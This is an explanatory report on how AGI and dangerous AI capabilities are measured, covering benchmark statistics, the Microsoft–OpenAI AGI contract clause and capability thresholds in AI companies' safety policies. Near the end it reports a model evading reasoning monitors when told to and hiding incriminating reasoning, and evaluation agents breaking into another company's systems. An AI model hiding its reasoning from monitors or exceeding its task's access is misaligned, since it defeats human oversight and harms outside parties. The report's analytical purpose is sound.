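The last item guards against innocent last-minute changes as well as cheating. According to TNW, Fortune found that five figures in OpenAI's launch post for Astra changed after publication. Astra's rate of invented answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that the model version, harness and grading are often still changing in the last hours before a launch. An outside tester and a dated result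 address both problems.

### How many questions and how many tries

Suppose a criterion requires a success rate of 90%, and a system gets 93 questions out of 100 right. If the questions are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the 95% confidence interval for the system's true success rate runs from about 86% to 97%. Part of that interval is below 90%, so the score doesn't establish that the system meets the criterion. For the whole interval to be above 90%, the system would need to get 96 out of 100 right, or the same 93% on about 400 questions.

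An author can instead set the pass mark at 90 out of 100 and accept that some systems will pass by luck. A system with a true rate of 88% would then pass about a third of the time. If it could take three independent versions of the test and its developer could report the best score, it would pass about 70% of the time. Requiring 96 out of 100 solves that problem, but a system with a true rate of 93% would then fail about five times in six. With a short test, reducing one of these errors increases the other, so reducing both takes a longer test.

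Success on one try is also different from success every time. If a system has an independent 3% chance of error on each try, it will answer a given question correctly five times in a row with probability 0.97^5, or about 86%. If it instead always fails on the same 3% of questions and never on the others, it will answer 97% of the questions correctly all five times. A score from asking each question once can't distinguish these two systems, so a tester who cares about reliability has to repeat the questions.

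*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark, published in November, has 544 prompts in groups of four close variants, and the paper reports results for 18 models. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When one success in several tries was enough, all five reached 100%. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them reached 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between the one-success score and the every-time score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

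Kelly and colleagues built the groups from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception. Neither point explains the gap, since the same models answered the same questions in each comparison.

The right figure depends on the purpose of the declaration. An employer who wants to leave a system unsupervised needs consistent performance. A safety team worried about a dangerous ability should look at the best of many tries, because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

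### Keeping the questions fresh

The usual remedy is to keep the questions private. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps 55 games for testing commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and guards another 55 more tightly for its competition. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or answers. But outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't see. The wrong physics answers in Humanity's Last Exam were discovered because the questions were public. The test's keeper can reduce this problem by letting a few outside experts inspect the questions in confidence. The keeper can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the questions, so that anyone can check later that nobody altered them.

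Questions written after a model is finished can't have been in its training data. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. The model therefore couldn't have memorised the game, although it may have read a great deal about the first *Slay the Spire*. Nobody knows how hard new questions are, and this is the main difficulty with using them. An author who commits to "80% correct" on an unwritten test is relying on the question writers to get the difficulty right. It is safer to set the threshold relative to the scores of people who take the same test at the same time.

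Testing people is relatively cheap. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation recruited 486 people and paid them at least $115 a session, or about $56,000 before bonuses if each came once. Its twelve runs of Astra cost about $359,000. Writing good tasks is harder to speed up. The foundation set up its own game studio and tried 414 candidate games to arrive at 135.

A computer can generate unlimited tasks, which avoids that labour. AGI Society mentions an early proposal by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe for a test that generates new interactive environments and adapts to the test-taker's ability. But a developer who obtains or can imitate the generator also has unlimited practice material, as seems to have happened with the first two ARC tests. Generated tasks can also look different but share one solution. The foundation checks for this by judging two games probably too similar if a single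 program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Other tests could use the same check.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, proposed an annual event at which testers would run the most general AI systems through a set of tasks. The organisers would change the tasks each year and not reveal them to developers beforehand. They also wanted the event to give forecasters questions that settle within a year, and to rank systems by generality instead of declaring each one general or not. One commenter, speaking also for several people connected with the research group Rethink Priorities, worried that a well-publicised contest would push developers to improve capabilities faster. Metaculus called the concern valid and said it should consult disinterested parties before going ahead.

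An annual event would suit a forecast better than a safety trigger, because a system released just after one event would wait most of a year for the next. Results from different years would also be hard to compare. To help with this, the organisers could run a few old models and a new sample of people through each year's tasks. If the old models scored much higher than the year before, the tasks had probably become easier. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a similar but smaller contest, with $50,000 in prizes for people who find simple tasks that leading models still get wrong. It will produce fresh questions quickly, but people will choose them because current models fail them, so a low score will be weak evidence of how often those models fail in ordinary use.

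## Writing AGI into a contract

Even a well-maintained test has practical effect only if someone has agreed to act on the result. Microsoft and OpenAI made an agreement of this kind in July 2019. Until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies twice changed how they would decide that, then dropped the condition before OpenAI had used it.

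### The 2019 agreement

OpenAI needed a great deal of money for computing. When announcing Microsoft's $1 billion investment, OpenAI (2019) explained that it had decided to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" because building a product to earn the money would have changed its focus. Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling these technologies. The deal excluded AGI itself. This was meant to stop a potentially world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

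The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes, 2026), which carries a short item from The Verge, reports that the companies define AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is almost identical to the one in OpenAI's charter and has the same gaps. The only difference is that the contract refers to "a system" rather than "systems", so a collection of specialised programs would not qualify. But a lawyer could argue that many specialised models behind a single interface are one system.

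Greg Brockman, who declared in 2026 that OpenAI had reached AGI, wrote in the 2019 announcement that an AGI would master a field of study to the level of a world expert, and would master more fields than any one person. A system with expert knowledge of thirty academic subjects would fit that description but might still fall well short of the contract's definition, since most paid work isn't academic.

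CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's account of its structure: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company, so its members were supposed to put the mission ahead of investors' returns. Microsoft could presumably have challenged a declaration in court. A judge would then have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means without an agreed test.

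Accounts differ on what Microsoft stood to lose. According to OpenAI, the licence didn't cover an AGI system, which implies that Microsoft would have kept its rights to the earlier models. Simon Willison, a software developer who traced the clause through OpenAI's announcements, writes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would have become "null and void". The difference would have mattered a lot when AGI was declared, because Microsoft had built products such as its Copilot assistants on the earlier models. It would have mattered less each year afterwards, as those models became outdated.

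The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Microsoft could therefore see the provision as a small concession, while OpenAI, which took the possibility of AGI seriously, could see it as a valuable one, so each could believe it had the better deal.

### "Sufficient AGI"

Microsoft put another $10 billion into OpenAI in 2023, and the companies added a definition of "sufficient AGI" based on profit. OpenAI capped the profits its early investors could receive. Microsoft's own cap was $92 billion at the time and rose later. According to The Decoder, citing The Information, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board found that the company's AI was capable of generating the maximum profits due to investors, even if it had not yet earned them.

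The more familiar figure of about $100 billion comes from an earlier report by The Information, which Willison quotes. It refers to the profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft. That report also states the condition differently: OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems could generate those profits. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* likewise describes profit as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have to outperform people at most work and also generate the returns.

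If profit was an extra requirement, the clause would have favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI would have had to meet two requirements instead of one. The clause would have favoured OpenAI if profit was a separate route, since OpenAI could then have ended Microsoft's exclusivity without showing that its AI outperformed people at most work. The second reading is somewhat more likely, because the 2025 report describes profit as a separate route and gives more detail about how the clause would operate.

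The figure makes more sense as a repayment rule than as a measure of intelligence, where it looks arbitrary. A bank gives up its claim on a house once the borrower has paid off the mortgage, and an investor might similarly give up exclusive rights to a technology once it can earn everything the investor is owed. The word "capable" was a risk for Microsoft, because the company could have lost its exclusivity while most of the $92 billion was still a forecast.

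### Profit as evidence of AGI

Profit is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but a company can earn $100 billion without general intelligence. Microsoft itself reported a profit of about $102 billion for the financial year ending in June 2025, mainly from software and cloud services. A single AI product, such as a system that only designed drugs, could eventually earn as much.

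A general system could also fail to earn the money. Suppose customers pay $1 trillion a year for an AI's work. If the developer keeps 20% of that as profit, it makes $200 billion a year and passes the $100 billion mark in six months. If rivals have equally good systems and competition cuts the margin to 1%, the developer makes $10 billion a year and needs ten years. The AI has the same abilities in both cases. The profit test would therefore be met later if several companies reached AGI at about the same time than if only one did.

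Which of these two faults the clause had depends on which reading is right. If a system had to meet both the original definition and the profit test, an unprofitable AGI would never have counted. If either was enough, a narrow system that made enough profit would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity.

Because the test depended on the ability to earn profits, it also lost much of the advantage of being measurable. Someone had to forecast the profits, and a forecast depends on the period it covers and on how much less a future dollar is worth than a present one. A product that earns $10 billion a year earns $100 billion over ten years, but those profits are worth only about $61 billion today if future profits are discounted at 10% a year. At the same discount rate, profits that continue forever are worth $100 billion today.

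In 2025 the target was either remote or already within reach, depending on which report of the definition one followed. OpenAI was making a loss and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so a test based on actual profits would have taken many years to meet. Yet in October 2025 OpenAI valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. Investors pay that much only if they expect very large profits. OpenAI's board could have cited the valuation as evidence that its technology was capable of earning $100 billion. Microsoft could have replied that investors were pricing in models OpenAI had yet to build, while the clause concerned systems it already had. Both arguments are reasonable, and the definition as reported doesn't settle which should win.

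### Who gained from an early declaration

OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, while Microsoft stood to gain from delay. A declaration would have let OpenAI sell its models through other cloud companies and keep its most valuable technology to itself. Until then, Microsoft kept its exclusive rights and received a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20%. If OpenAI's sales were $50 billion a year, that share would be $10 billion, or more than $800 million for each month of delay.

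Reports from 2025 show both companies favouring definitions that suited them. OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, according to Futurism, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Programming is only one occupation, and the contract required "most economically valuable work". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed talk of AGI milestones as benchmark-hacking and proposed global GDP growth of 10% a year as the sign instead. The world economy grows at around 3% a year, which doubles its size in about 23 years, whereas at 10% it would double in about seven. Like other criteria based on adoption, this one would probably be met only after AGI had existed for some time.

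OpenAI also had reasons not to declare AGI. It depended on Microsoft for computing, and it wanted Microsoft's support for turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Threatening to declare AGI was therefore more useful to OpenAI than declaring it. Microsoft asked OpenAI to remove the clause and OpenAI refused, according to Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). According to The Decoder, the Financial Times had earlier reported a proposal to let Microsoft keep investing in OpenAI and using its technology after AGI.

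The clause may also have affected what OpenAI published. In 2025 WIRED reported that people inside OpenAI had cited the Microsoft deal as a reason to hold back "Five Levels", a research paper about a scale like the one OpenAI had shown its staff in 2024. OpenAI denied that it had held the paper back to protect the partnership. Another explanation is that the paper did not meet the company's technical standards.

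WIRED's account is plausible because a published scale would have been useful evidence in a dispute. Suppose OpenAI had placed its best model at the second of five levels in January, and its board had declared AGI in June. Microsoft's lawyers would have asked how its models had advanced so far in five months. If the models had instead moved up the scale quickly, the board could have used that to justify a declaration. Either way, the paper would have limited what OpenAI could argue later, which gives lawyers a reason to oppose publishing it. The two explanations are compatible, since managers who are nervous about a paper's consequences may hold it to a higher technical standard. Outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered. But a contract of this kind gives any company that signs it a financial reason to be vague about its progress.

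### The expert panel of October 2025

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and completed a new agreement on 28 October. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but "an independent expert panel" would now have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025).

The new terms also made a declaration much less damaging to Microsoft. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Three things still depended on AGI:

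- **Exclusivity.** Microsoft's exclusive rights, and Azure's position as the only cloud through which customers could reach OpenAI's models by programming interface, would last until AGI.
- **Research methods.** Microsoft kept access to the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its systems until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. This covered models that OpenAI meant only for research or internal use.
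- **Revenue.** OpenAI would go on sharing its revenue until the panel verified AGI, although it would make the payments over a longer period.

OpenAI gave up the power to decide alone whether it had achieved AGI, which protected Microsoft from a sudden declaration. Microsoft also gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which OpenAI had reportedly barred it from doing until 2030. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before a declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, set well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, it got Microsoft's support for the restructuring, kept its consumer hardware out of the licence, and ended Microsoft's right of first refusal to supply its computing.

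The panel could protect Microsoft from a false declaration of AGI, but under the announced terms it would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. If OpenAI had built such a system and stayed silent, nobody else had an announced way to raise the question. This arrangement is reasonable between two companies when the one that can start the process also gains from it, but it would serve the public poorly, because they might want to know about an AGI that its maker preferred to keep quiet.

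The announcement also used three different expressions for the point at which these terms would end. Exclusivity lasted "until" AGI, the limits on computing power applied before AGI was "declared", and the revenue share continued until the panel "verifies" it. If the panel had taken a year to decide, OpenAI would have kept paying during that year, but a reader of the announcement can't tell whether Microsoft would have kept its exclusivity. The contract itself may have been clearer.

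In their announcements, neither company named any members of the panel, said who would choose them, or gave a standard of proof or a procedure. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted at the time that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. The choice of standard alone could have decided a case, since a 70% probability meets a "more likely than not" standard but not one that requires 90%.

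The announced terms also did not specify what would happen after a rejection. Suppose each panel review had an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving a system that fell short. OpenAI could have made a new declaration with each new model, and after three declarations the chance of at least one wrong approval would have been 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Requiring a waiting period between declarations, or new evidence for each one, would reduce this risk.

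Both chief executives had been playing down AGI, the concept the panel would rule on. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Altman had called it "not a super useful term" that August. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" at that point. A research team can work towards a loosely defined goal, but a panel deciding whether Microsoft should lose its share of the revenue can't wait for one party to define AGI after seeing the system.

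### From "unchanged" to abandoned

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, a direct rival of Microsoft in cloud computing. The same day OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own relationship had not changed. They wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were also unchanged.

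Outsiders learned very little from this, because the companies still didn't publish either one. An investor who read the statement could not tell whether the definition in force concerned work, profit or both. OpenAI and Microsoft presumably knew, so the statement may have been adequate for them, but nobody else could have checked a later claim that OpenAI had met the definition.

Two months later, on 27 April, the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, but the payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap, according to OpenAI's announcement (2026). Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft posted the same terms. Neither announcement mentions the term AGI, the panel or the size of the cap.

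Willison read the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. Brockman's remark in September that the contractual link no longer existed supports this reading. The panel had formally existed for six months, but the companies never announced that they had appointed anyone to it or that it had met.

| Version | Who could declare AGI | Who could check | Evidence | What depended on it |
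|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | No outside judge reported | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's rights to the AGI system, and perhaps more |
| 2023, "sufficient AGI" | OpenAI's board | No outside judge reported | Ability to generate the maximum profits due to investors | Microsoft's exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | An independent expert panel | Not published | Exclusivity, research methods, revenue share |
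| April 2026 | Nobody | Nobody | None needed | Nothing in the announced terms |

OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud company, and a cap on its payments to Microsoft. It gave up the chance to end those payments early by declaring AGI, and lost the share of revenue that Microsoft had been paying it. Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence and accepted the cap. In exchange, nothing OpenAI invented could now end the licence before 2032 or the payments before 2030, though the payments would stop earlier if they reached the cap.

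### What a workable clause would need

Two companies that still wanted to use AGI as a trigger could write a much better clause than any of these. They would choose a single definition and a test that fits it, and at signing they would fix the tasks, the wages used to weight them and the comparison group. If they also wanted a profit test, they would state whether a system had to pass both tests or either one. They would count only profits already earned, as shown in audited accounts, or else fix the period and discount rate for any forecast.

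They would then appoint the judges, or an outside body to choose them, before either side knew which conclusion the evidence supported. The clause would state the standard of proof as a number, and would set a deadline for the decision and a waiting period after a rejection. Either party could ask for a ruling. OpenAI would have to give the judges access to its unreleased models.

If OpenAI has to keep paying Microsoft $10 billion a year until the judges decide, Microsoft gains from every delay. To keep either side from profiting from a slow decision, the parties can put the disputed payments into an escrow account, where a third party holds them until the ruling. The money and interest then go back to OpenAI if the judges find that the system had met the definition on the day of the declaration, and to Microsoft otherwise.

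Reducing the revenue share in smaller steps would also lower the stakes of each judgment. In the same example, if the share falls from 20% to zero on one verdict, a borderline judgment about one system is worth $10 billion a year. If the share instead falls by five percentage points at each of four thresholds, each judgment is worth $2.5 billion a year. The parties would still argue, but they would have less reason to go to court over a few points on a test. The clause would also need a final date, after which the rights end whether or not anyone has built AGI.

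### Why the companies chose dates and a cap

The companies chose to rely on final dates and drop everything else. They explained this only in general terms, citing flexibility, certainty and greater predictability. A simple calculation shows why those benefits might be worth giving something up for, and why the original clause once seemed attractive to both sides.

Suppose OpenAI pays $10 billion a year for at most five years, and the payments stop after one year if it reaches AGI by then. It will pay either $10 billion or $50 billion. If OpenAI thinks there is an 80% chance of early AGI, it expects to pay

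0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = $18 billion.

If Microsoft puts the chance at 20%, it expects to receive

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 50 = $42 billion.

Both companies would prefer this clause to a fixed payment of $30 billion, because OpenAI expects to pay $12 billion less and Microsoft expects to receive $12 billion more. In effect they are betting against each other on when AGI will arrive. This fits reports that in 2019 OpenAI was planning for AGI while Microsoft's executives thought it was a fantasy.

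The advantage disappears as their forecasts converge. If both put the chance at 50%, both expect the clause to cost OpenAI $30 billion, the same as the fixed payment, and the fixed payment avoids an argument about what AGI means. Even if they disagree, each side would be better off with the fixed payment once it expects a dispute to cost it more than $12 billion. That cost could include lost business as well as legal fees, since a cloud company or large customer may hesitate to sign with OpenAI when a declaration could change who is allowed to sell its models. Nothing public shows which of these considerations influenced the companies in 2026. OpenAI also had an obvious reason to settle, because it wanted to sell through Amazon and other clouds without first proving that it had built AGI.

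OpenAI originally excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence so that no single profit-driven company would control it. The new terms serve that purpose less well. Microsoft now has a licence through 2032 that doesn't depend on whether a model is AGI. The licence is non-exclusive, so OpenAI can supply other companies too, but it can no longer use the clause to keep an AGI from Microsoft.

The cap, however, partly serves the purpose of the profit test, because it releases OpenAI early if its technology becomes enormously valuable, as the people who wrote the 2023 clause seem to have wanted. Suppose OpenAI's sales double each year from $50 billion, so that a 20% share comes to $10 billion, $20 billion, $40 billion and then $80 billion. With a cap of $100 billion, the payments would stop during the fourth year. If sales stayed at $50 billion a year, the payments would never reach the cap and would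 continue until the end date. An accountant can tell when the payments have reached the cap by adding them up, without forecasting profits or deciding whether the technology is AGI.

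## Writing capability thresholds into a safety policy

Microsoft and OpenAI no longer use AGI as a trigger, but AI companies still use if-then commitments in their safety policies to attach consequences to what their models can do. If a model has a named ability, called a capability threshold, the company must have stated safeguards in place before releasing the model, and sometimes before developing it further.

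A typical capability threshold, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The matching safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model.

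A threshold like this is much narrower than AGI, and people who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on whether a model helps with weapons. The standard of proof is usually lower too. Companies often apply the safeguards once they "cannot rule out" the ability, because missing a dangerous ability does far more harm than a false alarm.

Anthropic adopted a version of this standard in October 2024. Instead of specifying its tests in advance, it now requires its staff to make a positive case that a model is far enough below each threshold. The company argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In the current version of its policy, it says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will be decisive. So Anthropic commits in advance to the claim and the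 safeguards, but not to the measure. Tests do go out of date quickly, as the ARC-AGI series shows, but not specifying them leaves evaluators free to choose the evidence after seeing how a model performs. A company could limit that freedom by naming default tests and publishing its reasons whenever it departs from them.

Ruling out an ability also becomes hard as models approach a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which is close to what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. When a safeguard takes no more work than a report, a company can reasonably apply it without settling whether the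 model has crossed the threshold.

### How OpenAI handled a "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it had yet to release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the threshold. A model meets it if it can do either of the following:

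- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working ways to exploit them, without human help;
- devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It had used public and private automated benchmarks, as well as tests run by experts. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training. The company therefore built a new test set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the expert tests, Astra succeeded against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

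This evidence is narrower than the threshold. Two pieces of software are not "many" critical systems, and 20 flaws are a small sample. OpenAI reached its conclusion by judging the evidence as a whole, which is sensible for a safety trigger. But if a contract had used the same wording, the losing party could have disputed the finding.

Under the framework, a Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI also committed to halting further development at this level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Its accounts from August and September 2026 describe partial pauses instead. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after agents running one of its cyber evaluations broke into another company's systems (Astra was not involved). In August it paused any internal work with Astra that did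 not meet new security requirements. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. These steps may have satisfied the 2025 wording, if it was still in force, because OpenAI writes the safeguards and could end a halt by specifying them.

The safeguards had to deal with malicious users and with harmful actions by the model itself. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyber misuse, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI also uses classifiers to detect misuse, and it initially limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

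Another layer is software that monitors the model's written reasoning and can stop it from acting. This layer has become less dependable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, so the total risk may still have fallen, but a weaker monitor makes that harder to check.

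OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating. If the company had waited for confirmation before starting on safeguards, it would have had far too little time to build them. It gained another 25 days by acting when it could not rule the ability out.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* on 1 December, 89 days after the release. Both models compromised a simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run, while Sol had never succeeded. The institute believes the result supports the Critical rating. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so a real target could be harder. The institute also switched off the safeguards, so the result supports OpenAI's judgment of what the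 models can do, but not its judgment that the safeguards were good enough for release.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

Companies do not agree on which abilities to list. Anthropic's current policy, for example, has no threshold for cyberattacks. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that automates AI research. These thresholds come closest to testing for general capability, because research combines many skills and faster research could soon produce every other dangerous ability. Each company has one criterion for AI that replaces researchers and another for AI that speeds up progress.

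| Policy | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Twice the earlier rate of progress, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (Critical) | A research agent that is better than human scientists | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
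| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | AI use has substantially accelerated progress from historical rates |

Suppose AI triples the pace of progress for a year. That would exceed Anthropic's figure but fall well short of OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether it counts as "substantially". OpenAI also has a lower threshold, called High, for a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would.

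Replacing researchers is the criterion closer to AGI, although it covers only one line of work. A company could meet the speed criterion with much narrower tools, such as an AI that only writes and runs experiments, if they sped up research enough.

The criteria also differ in timing. Google DeepMind's criterion for speed requires that the acceleration has already happened, while Anthropic's is also met if the company expects it. Anthropic's wording better suits someone who wants safeguards in place before the acceleration, though someone who wants outsiders to be able to verify the finding may prefer Google DeepMind's.

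### What Anthropic means by twice as fast

Anthropic has changed its threshold several times since it published the first version of the policy in 2023.

| Version | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None; a threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt without help |
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
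| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that can compress two years of progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with progress defined as growth in AI capabilities |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress must be twice as fast as before, and not just twice as fast as it would be without AI |

The wording in version 3.0 was "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic acknowledged in April that readers could take this to mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive, and it chose the first meaning.

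The two meanings differ a lot because research also takes computing power, and making researchers more productive doesn't give them any more of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate of progress grows as productivity to the power 0.4. Doubling productivity would then speed up progress only about 1.3 times (2^0.4). Doubling the rate of progress would take about 5.7 times the productivity (2^(1/0.4)). If AI doubled researchers' productivity every six months, the second threshold would come nine months after the first.

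Anthropic's own example leads to a similar answer. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years produce a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so one year of doubled progress must do the same. If computing power still triples in that year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is equal to three normal years of algorithmic improvement (3³ = 27).

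Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments contribute about equally to such improvements. The gain in labour then has to be the square of the gain in speed, so tripling the speed takes nine times the labour. Cotra's full range is four to nine times the labour, which allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes. The required gain grows as researchers use up the easier ideas, and Cotra thinks it may now be about ten times.

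In July Anthropic closed another gap with version 3.4 of its policy. Suppose a capability index rose by at most 10 points a year before AI contributed much to research, and now rises by 13 but would rise by only 6 without AI's help. Progress is then more than twice as fast as it would be without AI, but only 1.3 times its earlier maximum, so it doesn't meet the threshold. The company reasoned that if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may continue at the same pace instead of speeding up further. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

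Version 3.4 was still the latest in November. Both of this year's clarifications made the threshold harder to meet while Anthropic's models were getting closer to it. The company next assessed its models as of 15 July, a week after the second clarification took effect. A critic could reasonably call this moving the goalposts. In Anthropic's favour, it published and dated each change and gave a reason. It described the April change as a clarification, although its changelog says the change involved "some substantive changes". Parties to a bet would have wanted to agree which wording applied before either side knew the figures.

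### Measuring AI's share of research

The companies have published several figures in 2026 on how much of their work AI does. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its figure from a securities filing. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based that estimate on ratings by its own models. Its staff told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that internal models were making them about 12 times as productive.

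Google DeepMind reported slower change. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

| Measure | Result | Nearest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic code that Claude wrote | Over 90% | None |
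| Anthropic research and development that Claude led | 26% | Replacing all researchers, but people still supervise |
| Productivity gain that Anthropic's staff report | About 12 times | None, without a model of how productivity affects progress |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | About twice the earlier rate | Anthropic's doubling of progress |
| Google DeepMind code changes that need a person | About 88% | Replacing a whole team, still far off |
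| Growth of Google DeepMind's capability index | Steady | Google DeepMind's acceleration, not met on this measure |

The shares aren't comparable between companies. A code change that an AI led and a person supervised could count towards both Anthropic's 26% and Google DeepMind's 88%.

AI can also write a large share of the code without speeding up progress much. Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI does 90% of that instantly. They save 27% of their time, which makes them 1/0.73, or about 1.37, times as productive. With the exponent of 0.4 from the earlier example, progress speeds up by only about 13%.

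The 12-fold gain would imply 12^0.4, or about 2.7 times the rate of progress, well past Anthropic's threshold. But people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding on automated research.

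Of these measures, only the growth of a capability index corresponds directly to a threshold. OpenAI's speed criterion would need another measure, the calendar time between model generations.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In its August risk report, Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

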